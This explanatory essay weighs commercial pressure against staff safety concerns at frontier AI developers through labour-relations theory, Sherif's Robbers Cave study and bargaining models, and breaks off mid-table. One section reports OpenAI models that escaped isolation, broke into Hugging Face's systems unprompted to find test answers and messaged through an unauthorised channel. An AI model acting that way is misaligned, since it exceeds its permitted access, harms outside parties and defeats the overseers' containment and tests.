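# Commercial pressure and staff safety concerns at AI companies: can shared goals settle the conflict?

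## What is the conflict, and who is on each side?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models; the best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They face commercial pressure to release new models quickly, which comes from investors, rivals and the extra money an earlier release earns. Some of the people who build the models have safety concerns, meaning they believe that a system, or the pace of its development, may seriously harm people both inside and outside the company.

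The conflict dates back to at least 2021, when seven employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI's leaders were putting market share ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). By November 2026, both companies faced the same complaint from their own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how bad the problem is because the companies do not disclose the details of unreleased models.

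### From training to deployment

Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. In pretraining, a computer process adjusts a huge number of internal values until the model predicts text well. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the work to growing something rather than designing it.

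A developer therefore learns much about its model only by testing it after it is built. Staff give the model tasks and watch what it does. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Others check alignment, or how well the model keeps to its developers' intended aims. Managers then compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires.

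Deployment means putting the model into use, and it often begins inside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff were using heavily for work such as coding but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Companies can also release a model to customers in stages. When OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model in September, it initially limited the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

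Speed and caution conflict at several points along this path, most plainly over testing time, because a finished model earns nothing from customers until it is released. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that a developer will fail unless its safety work has enough time at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe.

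Computing power is another, because chips that run safety experiments or monitor models cannot train a new model or serve customers at the same time. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI promised to use significantly more computing power to monitor their written reasoning. This may not be a sacrifice, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that all the developers invest less in safety than their own self-interest justifies, and that investing more would bring wider use and more sales. If he is right, part of the conflict is bad management, which the company could correct without anyone giving anything up.

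The conflict over when to launch is harder to dismiss. Inc. Russia observed in its report on the November dispute that a company can lose customers and its technical lead by delaying a launch, especially if rivals keep releasing stronger models. OpenAI said that month that it had temporarily halted some training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it up to internal safety standards.

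The final issue is whether to train the next model at all. Some of Mills' sources described a debate over keeping future models for internal use only, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. This is a considerable concession, because it means a cautious release policy cannot fully address the staff's complaint.

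### Interests, beliefs and values

People may disagree about a launch because they have different interests, as when one person gains from the launch and another bears the risk. They may also hold different beliefs about how large the risk is, or have different values and so disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

At a hypothetical company with a finished model, the safety lead wants six more weeks of testing, but the head of product wants to launch on Monday. Waiting would cost the company $200 million in profit, and a serious accident would do $100 billion of damage.

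Suppose first that they differ in their beliefs. The safety lead thinks that the extra testing would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, which avoids $500 million of expected damage. The head of product thinks the chance is only 0.1% and that testing would halve it, which avoids $50 million. Both are sincere and both count every victim, but the cost of waiting lies between their two figures, so they reach opposite answers. Evidence could bring them together. (Gathering it may take the same six weeks that they are arguing about.)

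Now suppose they agree on the safety lead's figures but have different interests. Waiting costs $200 million and avoids $500 million of damage, so it is worth doing if everyone's losses count. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected saving from waiting is $50 million, and it does better by launching. An executive who would personally prefer to wait still answers to shareholders who would lose the $200 million, some of which would go to a rival. This conflict is structural, meaning that it arises from the positions people occupy and would remain even if everyone were well-meaning and well-informed.

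More test results would not settle a conflict of values. Suppose the safety lead and the head of product agree that testing would cut the chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, avoiding $100 million of expected damage, and both count everyone's losses equally. Adding up the expected gains and losses favors launching without the delay. The safety lead still objects, because some of the damage would be deaths and the people at risk never agreed to the gamble. The head of product replies that a useful model saves lives too, so delaying it would also lead to deaths.

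Real disputes mix all of these, and each side is tempted to reclassify what the other says. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favourable regulation, in effect treating a stated belief as a disguised interest. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere. That is one journalist's assessment, and a company's leaders can believe their own warnings while the company profits from a reputation for caution.

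There is some evidence that beliefs vary independently of commercial position. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. Anthropic, which like OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The comparison is loose because the companies were judging different models.

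### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 brought the conflict into the open. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do, and it meant to keep them isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. No human had directed them to do so.

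OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The models obtained a limited amount of private data, and their test scores did not improve. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

In late May, according to OpenAI's account, a team at the company saw a model reach the internet without permission and exchange messages through a channel that should not have existed. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI does not blame commercial haste for this, and nothing in its account shows that haste was the cause. The episode still bears on relations between staff and management, because it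 shows that one part of a company can have a warning while the people making decisions proceed without it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nine people told the New York Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too fast.

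Staff requests were modest at first. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. A policy specialist who had spoken to signatories said many of them did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned, some employees were urging their executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

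### The parties

Senior leaders signed the statement, so the conflict is not simply between management and staff. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Investors supply the money and expect growth in return. Their financial loss is limited to the value of their shares, however much damage the company does to others. Investors have been told of the danger. Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share sale listed "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, as Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (2026) noted.

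Executives answer to those investors, yet many of them voice the same fears as their staff. In June 2025 the Russian-language outlet Holod, citing Axios, reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but Amodei is no less worried than Hubinger. Even so, employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and might choose profits over safety. If the estimates are honest, much of that distrust must be about interests or values, and comparing probabilities will not remove it.

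Safety staff run the tests, build safeguards and study alignment. They tend to see bad results first, but someone else usually decides whether to launch. Other researchers work on making models more capable, and for them professional success has meant speed. Some have become uneasy about that speed. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the statement, wrote that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Product staff turn models into things that customers pay for, so delays disrupt their schedules. Their views also differ, and the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, signed the statement.

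The number of employees who want caution is harder to estimate. In a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. The headcounts come from LinkedIn and include people who play no part in building models, and not signing is weak evidence of disagreement. The signatories were also divided. One OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

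### How this differs from a dispute over wages

In a dispute over AI safety, most of the possible harm falls on people outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's decision to resume testing. In a wage dispute, by contrast, the company pays for what the staff gain, the people who bargain live with the result, and chief executives do not normally sign their employees' petitions for higher pay.

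A bonus cannot settle such a dispute, because it compensates employees rather than the people exposed to the risk. Agreement between managers and staff does not prove that the outcome is good either, since both may profit from a launch whose risks fall on people outside the company. Employees who object are speaking for a public that did not appoint them, and a manager may fairly ask why their judgement should prevail over the company's.

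The difference between the two sides narrows in the worst case, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill both shareholders and staff. This strengthens the reply managers often make, that both sides want the same thing. When OpenAI endorsed the July statement, it described its core mission as ensuring that powerful AI "benefits everyone". After Anthropic's share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Few of the worried employees would object to either aim.

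A shared goal is an aim that managers and staff both hold. Scholars of work have long disagreed about how far such goals can settle conflicts between them. Unitarists see the firm as a team with one purpose, while pluralists see it as a set of groups whose legitimate interests partly conflict. At an AI company, employees may believe that the company is moving dangerously fast, and managers may answer that everyone there wants AI that is safe and benefits all. The question is whether that answer can settle the conflict or whether something else must.

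## What does labour theory say about common goals at work?

Alan Fox, a trade-union historian and lecturer in industrial sociology at Oxford, wrote *Industrial sociology and industrial relations* (1966) as a research paper for the Donovan Commission, a British Royal Commission that was examining relations between workers and managers at a time of growing industrial conflict. Fox argued that people interpret events at work through a frame of reference, a set of assumptions about what a firm is and what holds it together. A manager who assumes that everyone in the firm wants the same thing will see a strike as a breakdown, while a union representative who assumes that interests differ may see it as an ordinary part of working life.

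Fox described two frames in his 1966 paper, the unitary and the pluralistic, and added a radical one in *Beyond Contract* (1974). Scholars now usually call the first two unitarism and pluralism.

Fox took much of the contrast from Norman Ross of Birmingham University, according to *Alan Fox and the managerial "unitary" frame of reference in unionised companies*. Ross had worked on a study of five Birmingham factories that were introducing incentive pay. At one with a reputation as a good employer, managers regarded the union branch secretary's presence as an intrusion. In 1958 Ross wrote that most managers saw their firm as a single integrated system, which made any union look like an outsider. He proposed that they think of it as a "plural society" instead. Ross also argued that unions give organised expression to interests that already differ, rather than bringing conflict into a firm.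 Fox made this point in two of his paper's best-known sentences, which come almost word for word from Ross, whom he inadvertently failed to credit.

Budd and Bhave (2008), in *Values, Ideologies, and Frames of Reference in Employment Relations*, define a frame as how someone sees the world and an ideology as how that person wants others to see it. An executive can therefore promote one theory of the firm while acting on another. A mission statement is evidence of what a company's leaders want people to believe, but only their decisions can show whether they believe it themselves.

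### The firm as a team

Unitarists believe that the members of a firm already share a common purpose and naturally cooperate. They see conflict as a malfunction caused by misunderstanding, weak leadership or people who put their own group's interests first. In their view, an appeal to the common purpose reminds people of a goal they do share but have lost sight of. The remedy they propose is better communication and leadership, with discipline for anyone who still refuses to cooperate.

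In the previous section's example, the safety lead at an AI company wants six more weeks of testing and the head of product wants to launch on Monday. A unitarist chief executive would bring them together, remind them that the company exists to build safe AI, and look for what had gone wrong between them. Perhaps the head of product had never seen the latest test results. This could work well if the two differed only in their beliefs about the risk.

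Fox objected that behaviour at work depends not only on the people involved but also on the technology they work with, the structure of authority, and the system of rewards and punishments (quoted at length in Cradden, 2011, *Unitarism, pluralism, radicalism ... and the rest?*). These create roles, and each role carries a pattern of behaviour that is partly independent of whoever fills it. If the safety lead became head of product, with a launch date to meet and a bonus that depended on sales, she might soon want to launch on Monday too. Urging people to behave differently can do little about this, because it doesn't change their roles.

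Fox thought managers like the team image, though it describes firms badly, because it serves them as an ideology. He called unitarism an instrument by which managers "reassure themselves and public opinion that the cause of failure lies elsewhere". If the firm is a team, someone who objects to its direction is either confused or disloyal, and managers need not ask whether the objection is right. Seeing the firm as a team also leads staff to accept decisions they had no part in.

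Fox wrote that managers had a "genuine incapacity to understand" some of the conflict they faced, and that they got emotional satisfaction from the idea of a team. He was not accusing them of lying. But a convenient belief may still be true, and managers would find talk of a team useful even at a firm where everyone did want the same thing.

In the early 1970s Fox extended his account to include the law. Managers' authority rests on the owners' property rights and on the employment contract, which carried over the right to discipline staff from Britain's old master-and-servant laws. Until 1875, workers who broke those laws could face criminal penalties. Employees no longer face such penalties, but managers who describe the workplace as a team usually still have the legal power to hire and dismiss its members.

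### The firm as a set of competing interests

Pluralists regard conflict between a firm's groups as normal and often legitimate, even though the groups need one another. They think it comes from how the firm is organised, so it would continue even under excellent managers. The groups share an interest in the firm's survival, but according to *Looking 'beyond the factory gates'* (Siebert, Martin and colleagues, 2015), Fox thought this interest rarely affected the firm's daily conduct.

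That remark matters for AI companies, where the shared interest is sometimes the survival of humanity. Managers and safety staff can both want this very much and still be unable to work out from it whether a particular model needs two weeks of testing or eight.

The pluralist remedy is negotiation under agreed rules. For Fox in 1966, this meant collective bargaining, in which unions and employers settle terms for a whole workforce. By giving up some of their power, managers keep overall control. At the imaginary AI company, a pluralist might give the safety lead an agreed right to postpone any launch that failed a particular test. The two sides would negotiate the test before either knew which launch it would delay.

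Managers accept this kind of bargaining more readily on some subjects than on others. Fox distinguished market relations, the terms on which a firm hires labour, from managerial relations, the way managers direct people once hired. He noticed that many firms would negotiate with unions over the first but deny them any say in the second. A safety dispute at an AI company is almost entirely about managerial relations, since it concerns what to build and when to release it. On Fox's account, staff who ask for more caution want influence where managers guard their authority most closely.

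Surveys of British managers in 1980, 1990 and 2000, described in *Old frames and new lenses* (Barry and Wilkinson, 2021), support him on this point. In the surveys, managers' attitudes to unions softened as unions lost members and influence, but managers still opposed sharing decisions with them.

Even a celebrated example of pluralism is doubtful. In 1960 Esso negotiated changes in working practices with all the unions at its Fawley oil refinery, and Fox's colleague Allan Flanders presented the agreements as a model for British industry. Bruce Ahlstrand re-examined them thirty years later and concluded that Esso's managers had thought as unitarists all along. Fox came to believe that many employers turned pluralist when labour was scarce and went back to their old attitudes when it became plentiful.

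### What never reaches the table

By 1974 Fox had lost faith in the pluralist remedy. Bargaining produces fair agreements only if the parties have roughly equal power, and he no longer thought they did. Most employees need a wage more urgently than a large employer needs any one of them.

Fox's deeper objection was that negotiation inside a firm "takes place only at the margins". Power and upbringing lead employees to accept the main structure of the firm long before they negotiate, so they argue only about details. He had called pluralism "enlightened managerialism" the year before.

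Suppose the safety lead gets four of the six weeks she wanted. A pluralist would call this a reasonable compromise. A radical would point out that nobody discussed whether the company should have promised its investors a launch this quarter, or whether investors should have any say in the matter. Radicals think that conflict comes from unequal control over work and its products, and that appeals to common purpose hide this inequality and help staff live with it.

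Their remedy is to change who owns and controls the firm. Peter Ackers, in *Rethinking the Employment Relationship*, notes that Fox treated public ownership as necessary but not sufficient and was very vague about how to achieve it. Wood and Elliott (1977), in *A Critical Evaluation of Fox's Radicalisation of Industrial Relations Theory*, doubted that Fox had fundamentally broken with pluralism. Public ownership might not slow an AI company down, since a government may have its own reasons to hurry.

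These doubts don't refute the argument about the margins, because it can be right even if Fox had no good alternative. It is a reason to look at what managers and staff never discuss, as well as at who wins their arguments.

### High trust and low trust

*Beyond Contract* also explains how a workplace can lose the goodwill that an appeal to common purpose relies on. Fox started from discretion, meaning how much a job leaves to the worker's judgement. An employer that breaks work into narrow tasks and checks each one shows that it does not trust the worker. The worker responds by doing only what the contract requires. The employer sees this as proof that the checks were needed and adds more.

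Fox associated high-trust relations, by contrast, especially with professionals, who have wide discretion and control their own work because they are committed to the organisation's values. But he thought professionals could also fall into the spiral. In 1989 Ken Starkey used Fox's theory to study schoolteachers, hospital consultants, general practitioners and college lecturers, whose employers had begun to make them account more closely for their time. He found that this had created a low-trust dynamic among them too.

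Researchers at AI companies look much more like Fox's professionals than his factory workers. Many of them chose the work partly for its purpose, so an appeal to the mission has an advantage it would lack on an assembly line. Managers could lose that advantage if they answered a safety dispute by restricting who could see test results. Fox would expect researchers to take this as a sign of distrust and become suspicious of managers' motives in turn. In later research, reviewed by Siebert and colleagues, Skinner and colleagues found that promises made in talk of trust often go unmet, and that this destroys trust further. An unkept promise about safety may therefore leave a company worse off than if it had promised nothing.

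### Employment as a market exchange

All three of Fox's frames treat a job as a continuing relationship, but many economists see it as a trade. *Competing Frames of Reference on the Employment Relationship* (Budd, Kammeyer-Mueller and Pohler, 2025) treats this view as a separate frame and calls it neoliberal. Budd and Bhave had earlier called it egoist. The 2025 paper's other frames are unitarism, pluralism and a critical frame, which extends Fox's radicalism from class to inequalities of sex and race.

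In the free-market frame, employer and employee each pursue their own interest and deal with each other for as long as both gain. Conflict does not last, because a dissatisfied employee can find a better job. In this frame, unions and labour regulations only get in the way, whereas unitarists consider them unnecessary, pluralists useful and critical scholars inadequate. A company's mission is part of what it offers employees, alongside pay. Someone who thinks the company has abandoned its mission can leave, and if enough good people do so, the loss of their skills penalises the company for its recklessness.

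This argument is somewhat persuasive in an industry where rivals compete for the same few researchers. But a trade between a company and a researcher reflects only what those two care about. The people a dangerous model would harm have no part in it, even in a perfectly competitive labour market.

The other frames have a similar gap, because they mostly cover disputes over what employees want for themselves. Budd and Bhave's list of employee interests could partly close it, because it includes fulfilment and a sense of identity as well as income, fairness and control. An engineer who believes her work endangers the public has already lost some of both, though the harm to others would be far greater. But her manager could restore her peace of mind by moving her to a harmless project, and the dangerous one would continue without her.

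The choice of frame also affects what counts as employee voice. Budd and colleagues point out that researchers in organisational behaviour, most of whom they consider unitarists, commonly define voice as comments meant to improve how the organisation works. Pluralists also include demands that go against the employer's objectives. Under the narrower definition, a safety lead is exercising voice when she says that testing will prevent an embarrassing failure, but may not be when she says that the company should accept a $200 million loss to protect strangers. Staff who want managers to listen therefore have a reason to present a moral objection as business advice, which can make the two sides seem to agree more than they do.

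### Do these theories overstate conflict?

Fox's account of power had a lasting influence in Britain, where scholars such as Paul Edwards combined it with pluralism. These radical pluralists argue that every employment relationship contains a "structured antagonism", because an employer must get more value from people's work than it pays them, and must control them while relying on their creativity.

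Ackers calls his alternative neo-pluralism. He accepts that work always has some potential for conflict, but he thinks the radical-pluralists treat conflict as normal and cooperation as something that needs explaining, when most people's experience of work is the reverse. He also complains that the theory is too general, because it describes a millionaire footballer and an Indian factory worker in the same terms and so explains little about either. In his view, researchers have to study particular places and periods to find out how much conflict a workplace has and who holds the power there.

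Several of Ackers's objections fit AI researchers well. He argues that employees gain power when labour is scarce, that those near the top of the labour market can bargain well as individuals, and that many professionals own substantial capital, so society does not divide neatly into workers and owners. He also argues that national institutions matter, observing that Sweden and West Germany built much more trusting workplaces than Britain after the Second World War, though all three were capitalist countries.

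In *'Zones of contention' in industrial relations*, Dobbins, Hughes and Dundon (2020) reply on behalf of the radical-pluralists that Ackers has mistaken a claim about underlying structure for a claim about daily life. They agree that cooperation is more common than conflict from day to day, since no organisation could survive otherwise. In their view, the antagonism is structural, and whether it becomes open conflict depends on how managers run the workplace and on the institutions around it.

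This answers the charge of exaggeration but makes the theory harder to test, because a peaceful workplace is now consistent with it. Ackers's case also has a weakness when applied to AI. A researcher with scarce skills can bargain for a higher salary or a better project, which the company can easily grant. Delaying a model that rivals are about to match is a much larger request, so her power over her own terms of employment is not evidence that she has power over the launch.

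### The case for the team

Unitarism contains a serious argument, although the success of Fox's critique has made it easy to dismiss. Unitarists argue that an employer who treats people well gets loyal and productive staff, so the business does better and can afford to keep treating them well. Budd and colleagues describe this reasoning as central to unitarism, and it doesn't require anyone to be naive or selfless. Cradden, who is not a unitarist, holds that employment is membership of a community as well as an exchange of work for money. If so, an appeal to common purpose correctly describes one of these two aspects of the relationship.

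Some conflicts also fit the unitarist view. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, one OpenAI team had seen a warning sign, but leaders missed its significance. Better communication might have stopped the tests, and people would have lost only some time. If Mowshowitz is right that developers underinvest in safety, that would be another example.

Research on trust also supports unitarists. Graham Dietz studied partnership agreements, in which managers and unions commit to working together, and the people he spoke to mostly reported major improvements in trust, even after bitter disputes. But because these agreements involved unions, pluralists can also claim his result. As unitarists would expect, David Guest and colleagues found in 2008 that trust was more strongly associated with direct participation, where managers deal with employees themselves, than with participation through representatives.

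Siebert and colleagues also review less encouraging findings. Butler, Gover and Tregaskis concluded from a case study that a stable partnership required both trust between local managers and employees and a strong union to push managers into good practice. John Godard found that "high-performance" management methods, many of which were supposed to build trust, had uncertain effects. The programmes tended to be fragile, and workers seemed to become disillusioned with them over time.

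Siebert and colleagues read 130 works on trust between employers and employees and judged that the great majority assumed the two sides shared a purpose. The reviewers admit that this classification is subjective. Such an assumption is a problem for the evidence as a whole, because researchers who start from it can show that trusted managers get better results but are badly placed to discover whether staff were right to trust them.

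Workers have believed less in shared goals than surveys once suggested. Researchers used to ask them whether a firm was like a football team, with everyone on the same side, and took agreement as a sign that they saw the firm as unitarists do. In 1975, Harvie Ramsay looked more closely at what workers meant and found far fewer unitarists than the usual reading implied. An employee of an AI company who endorses its mission may likewise mean only that she approves of the goal, and may still doubt that her managers will put it first.

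### Predictions for an AI company

These scholars wrote about other workplaces, so their predictions for AI companies have to be inferred. The table applies each frame to a frontier developer whose managers and staff profess the same mission.

Some of the frames are hard to disprove, because a unitarist can blame any conflict on bad management and a radical can attribute any agreement to conditioning. The last column therefore gives, for each frame, a result that its supporters would struggle to explain away. Disputes in which both sides accept the same risk estimate are especially useful, because misunderstanding cannot explain much of the disagreement.

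| Frame | What the appeal to a shared mission achieves | When it fails | What would show the frame wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitarist | It settles most disputes, because people with the same mission disagree mainly through misunderstanding. | Managers communicate badly, or staff stop believing that they mean what they say. | Serious conflict persists although staff trust their managers and both sides agree on the facts. |
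| Pluralist | It helps the two sides to negotiate, and settles disputes only where caution is cheap. | Caution would cost the company revenue or its lead, and staff have no agreed way to influence the decision. | Managers repeatedly accept large commercial losses for the sake of the mission, with no pressure from staff and no rule that obliges them to. |
| Neo-pluralist | It can create real common values where staff have bargaining power and institutions support cooperation. | Staff are easy to replace, or the surrounding institutions reward haste. | Conflict is equally severe whatever power staff have and whatever institutions surround the company. |
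| Radical | It wins consent to a course that owners and investors have largely fixed in advance. | Staff begin to question who controls the company and whether it should be racing at all. | Through ordinary bargaining, staff get an investor-owned company to give up a central commercial aim, and the change lasts. |
| Free-market | It attracts and keeps people who value the mission, perhaps for less pay. | Staff decide that another employer offers a better combination of pay and purpose. | Many dissatisfied staff with good offers elsewhere stay and fight, or large numbers leave and the company loses nothing by it. |

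## When have shared goals ended disputes between groups?

In 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested whether a common goal could reconcile two groups that disliked each other. His team ran a summer camp for boys of eleven and twelve at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The researchers chose boys who were similar but did not know each other. All were healthy, did well at school, and came from stable Protestant families. The boys thought they were at an ordinary camp, but their counsellors were researchers who secretly took notes.

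*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes three stages. At first two groups of boys, the Eagles and the Rattlers, lived apart, and each developed its own leaders and habits. The researchers then set them against each other in a tournament whose prizes only one group could win. The boys were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

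In the third stage the researchers tried to undo the hostility, starting with simple contact. They brought the groups together seven times, usually for something pleasant such as a film or a meal, and left them to themselves, but the groups stayed hostile. At one lunch the boys threw rolls and mashed potato at each other for almost ten minutes.

The researchers then gave the groups what Sherif called superordinate goals. He defined these in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) as goals that strongly appeal to both groups but that neither can reach with its own resources. Many shared goals do not meet this definition. For example, two laboratories may both want to cure a disease, but each can work on it without the other.

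The staff secretly shut off the camp's water, blocked the tap on the storage tank, and announced that they needed about 25 people to find the fault. The boys searched the pipeline in separate teams, met at the tank, and spent most of an hour taking turns trying to unblock the tap with each other's knives. When the water came, the Rattlers let the thirstier Eagles drink first, but the two groups threw food at each other again that evening.

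More tasks followed over the next few days. The groups agreed to pay $3.50 each towards hiring a film, although this cost each Eagle 39 cents and each Rattler only 31. They also agreed to take turns entering the dining hall first. When the driver pretended that the truck for fetching their lunch would not start, the two groups pulled it together, using the rope from their tug-of-war in the tournament. On the way home the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milk for everyone.

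The researchers questioned the boys at the end of the hostile stage and again at the end of the camp:

| Measure | Rattlers' view of Eagles | Eagles' view of Rattlers |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4% → 36.4% | 7.5% → 23.2% |
| Dislikes that named the other group | 75% → 15% | 95% → 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% → 4.5% | 76.9% → 22.6% |

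These are large changes for a few days of cooperation, though most boys still chose their friends from their own group. But the tournament that caused the conflict was over before Sherif introduced the cooperative tasks. Managers at AI companies usually appeal to a shared mission while the revenue targets and rivals are still there.

Sherif's design also leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain. He had no comparison group that simply waited, and he tried the remedy at only one camp, with twenty boys. The food fights stopped the morning after the water shortage, but that was also when the cook warned that the mess was taking time she needed to cook good meals.

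### The abandoned camp

Sherif had run two earlier camps, in Connecticut in 1949 and in New York State in 1953, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*. The psychologist Gina Perry read his archived notes for her book *The Lost Boys* and found that he had called off the 1953 study, the New Statesman reported. By her account, the boys had made friends before the staff divided them and would not turn on each other even when the staff tried to provoke them.

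Sherif mentioned the 1953 camp in his 1958 paper and cited an article based on it, but he drew his conclusions from the other two camps and did not tell readers that this one had failed. The failure weakens his claim that competition is enough to make groups hostile. It has less bearing on his remedy, shared goals, because the 1953 study ended before he tested it.

Perry's criticism of how the adults behaved does more to weaken the case for shared goals as a remedy. Boys who had been to other camps expected counsellors to step in and encourage good sportsmanship. Sherif's staff mostly let the hostility continue, and in 1953 a senior counsellor called the members of a winning team "soft" for congratulating their opponents, according to The Psychologist. If the boys were hostile partly because the adults seemed to want it, some of their later friendliness may also have been a response to what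 the adults seemed to want.

The study is also open to an ethical objection, because the boys did not know they had been in an experiment until Perry contacted them. She was in effect debriefing them some sixty years late, which she discusses in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (2018).

Leyla Sanai, reviewing Perry's book for The Spectator, wrote that Sherif discarded results that did not fit his theory. That seems fair about 1953 but too strong about 1954, since he and his colleagues reported both the food fight that followed the water shortage and the Eagles' weaker change in attitude.

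### When the joint effort fails

The boys' joint efforts at Robbers Cave always succeeded. The water came back and the truck started, so nobody could tell whether the boys became friendlier because they had worked together or because they had succeeded. Worchel (1973) separated the two in *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort*, an experiment with Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger that they published in 1977.

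The experimenters recruited 494 students at the University of North Carolina and ran 50 sessions, each with two small teams. In the first half of a session, the teams competed for a cash prize, cooperated for it, or worked independently. The experimenters then merged the two teams and gave them two joint tasks, writing a slogan for a toothpaste and sharing out trucks among drivers. They promised everyone 50 cents for each answer that met a standard, but there was no standard. Instead, they told a randomly chosen half of the merged groups that they had succeeded at both tasks and the other half that they had failed at both.

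Students then rated members of the other team from 1 (like very much) to 31 (dislike very much). Former competitors who had succeeded together gave an average rating of 10.3. Those who had failed together gave 19.4, which was worse than before they joined forces. Teams that had cooperated from the start liked each other slightly more after failing together than after succeeding. Worchel suggested that former rivals could readily blame each other for failure because they were already used to thinking badly of each other.

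Worchel, Axsom and colleagues (1978) found the same exception. Cooperation made teams like each other more unless they had previously competed and then failed at a joint task. The researchers also dressed some teams in different uniforms, and teams that had competed in them disliked each other most after the first phase.

These experiments involved stakes as small as fifty cents and a toothpaste slogan, far lower than in a dispute over a dangerous technology, and they all measured liking rather than whether a settlement was fair. They still suggest a difficulty for AI companies. When safety work succeeds, no accident happens, so a delay that prevented one looks the same as an unnecessary delay, while a failure is visible to everyone. Managers and safety staff who already distrust each other may therefore share few visible successes and some public failures.

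### Four kinds of bargaining

Managers and workers nearly always have something to divide, while Sherif's boys had little once the tournament was over. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Richard Walton and Robert McKersie tried to explain how managers and workers handle common and opposed interests at once. They distinguished four processes that usually occur together in a single negotiation.

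In distributive bargaining, one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side has a target and a limit past which it would prefer no deal, and each tries to learn the other's limit while hiding its own. In integrative bargaining, the two sides look for terms that are better for both, which they can find only if they are frank about what they need and how much they need it.

In the third process, which Walton and McKersie called attitudinal structuring, negotiators try to change how much the two sides trust and respect each other, as Sherif did with his tasks. The fourth is bargaining within each side. A union negotiator has to persuade the members to accept a deal, and a manager has to persuade the board. The Eagles' leader, Mason, wanted to keep apart from the Rattlers until the end, but his group gradually stopped following him on this.

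Joint problem-solving and bargaining interfere with each other. A negotiator who admits that a week's delay would cost the company very little helps to solve the joint problem, but also reveals how far the company could give way, which the other side can exploit. A shared goal can make people more willing to be frank, but they still have to bargain over matters where frankness puts them at a disadvantage.

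### Bargaining over a launch date

Suppose the head of product at the invented AI company from earlier accepts the safety lead's figures. Delaying Monday's launch for six weeks of testing would cost the company $200 million in profit and halve the 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, with each week contributing equally. The company would pay for a tenth of any damage.

If the two sides treat this as a purely distributive problem, they will probably compromise on three weeks. But they could release the model on Monday to a small number of vetted customers, with its most dangerous capabilities switched off, and keep testing for six weeks before the general release. Suppose revenue from the early customers reduces the lost profit to $80 million, and serving them adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk.

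| Terms | Profit lost | Chance of accident | Cost to the company: lost profit plus a tenth of expected damage | Cost to everyone: lost profit plus all expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch on Monday | $0 | 1% | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| Three-week delay | $100 million | 0.75% | $175 million | $850 million |
| Six-week delay | $200 million | 0.5% | $250 million | $700 million |
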